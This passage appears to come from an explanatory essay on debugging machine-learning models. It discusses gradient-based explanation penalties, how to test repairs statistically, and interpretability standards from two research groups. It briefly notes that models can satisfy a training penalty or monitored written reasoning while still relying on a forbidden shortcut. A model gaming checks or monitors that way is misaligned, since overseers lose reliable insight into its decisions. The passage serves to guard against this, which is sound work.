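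"Right for the right reasons" training also penalises explanations, but its explanations are slopes, mathematical properties of the model that measure how its output changes with each input. If the slope for the hospital tag is zero throughout a range, the model doesn't depend on the tag in that range. Written reasoning has no such fixed connection to the decision. However, the slope penalty applies only at the training examples, so a model can satisfy it and still depend on the tag elsewhere.

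An operator can reduce the risk by using separate evidence for training and testing. If engineers train a model to produce better heatmaps, they should test it by erasing the tag from X-rays, not by looking at more heatmaps. If they monitor a language model by reading its written reasoning, they should keep that reasoning out of the reward and judge the repair by what the model does.

### How to test a repair

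An engineer can first test the repaired system on the stored cases that revealed the fault. A model can learn to handle those cases and still fail on similar ones, so she also needs new cases in which the fault could occur, such as X-rays of healthy patients with the tag. If the system makes no such error in n new cases, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, so she needs about 300 new cases without an error to conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

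She also needs cases that the old system got right. Suppose a system misses a share m of all hazards, and a repair corrects a share c of the misses but breaks a share b of the correct detections. The detection rate then changes by

c × m − b × (1 − m)

which is positive only if m is greater than b / (b + c). With the best steering result, where c is 0.24 and b is 0.06, the repair helps only a system that misses more than 20 per cent of hazards. A system that missed 10 per cent would get worse, with detections falling from 90 to 87 per cent, if the repair had the same effects on it. An engineer who reported only that the repair corrected a quarter of the misses would conceal this.

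A comparison with a random change of the same size shows how much of the improvement is noise. In the medical study, a random direction at strength 1 corrected seven misses and turned seven correct detections into misses, so a small number of corrections was weak evidence that a repair had worked. For a repair made by retraining, the equivalent comparison is to train the model again without the repair, using a different random seed, and count how many decisions change.

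Orgad and colleagues propose similar standards for research that claims to make models understandable. A repair based on a model's internals should outperform simple alternatives such as a better prompt. It should work across different versions of the model and the task, and leave unrelated abilities unchanged. Changing the part of the model named in the explanation should also have the predicted effect. They want researchers to say what their findings would allow someone to do and, where possible, to try it, though they do not expect every study to produce a repair.

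Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a translation model has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, and one neuron activates when the model chooses the masculine. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. An engineer who switched it off because she thought it was a bias about doctors might stop the model from correctly translating sentences about men. To find out which it represents, she has to test the neuron on sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

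The two papers share two authors, Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez, but differ in emphasis. Orgad and colleagues argue that research on models' internals is already useful for many purposes. Lee and colleagues consider steering with sparse autoencoder features too unreliable for debugging in its current form, partly because a feature found in one kind of text may work differently in another. The medical study supports Lee and colleagues' caution about steering, but the successes with training data and concept removal are reason to be more hopeful about other repairs.

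An engineer can test her understanding of a fault and its repair by writing down, before she runs the repaired system, which stored decisions should change. Suppose she expects the repair of a postcode rule to turn 100 refusals into approvals. If only 40 of them change, along with 300 decisions unrelated to postcodes, she has misunderstood the fault or the repair, even if the system has become more accurate overall.
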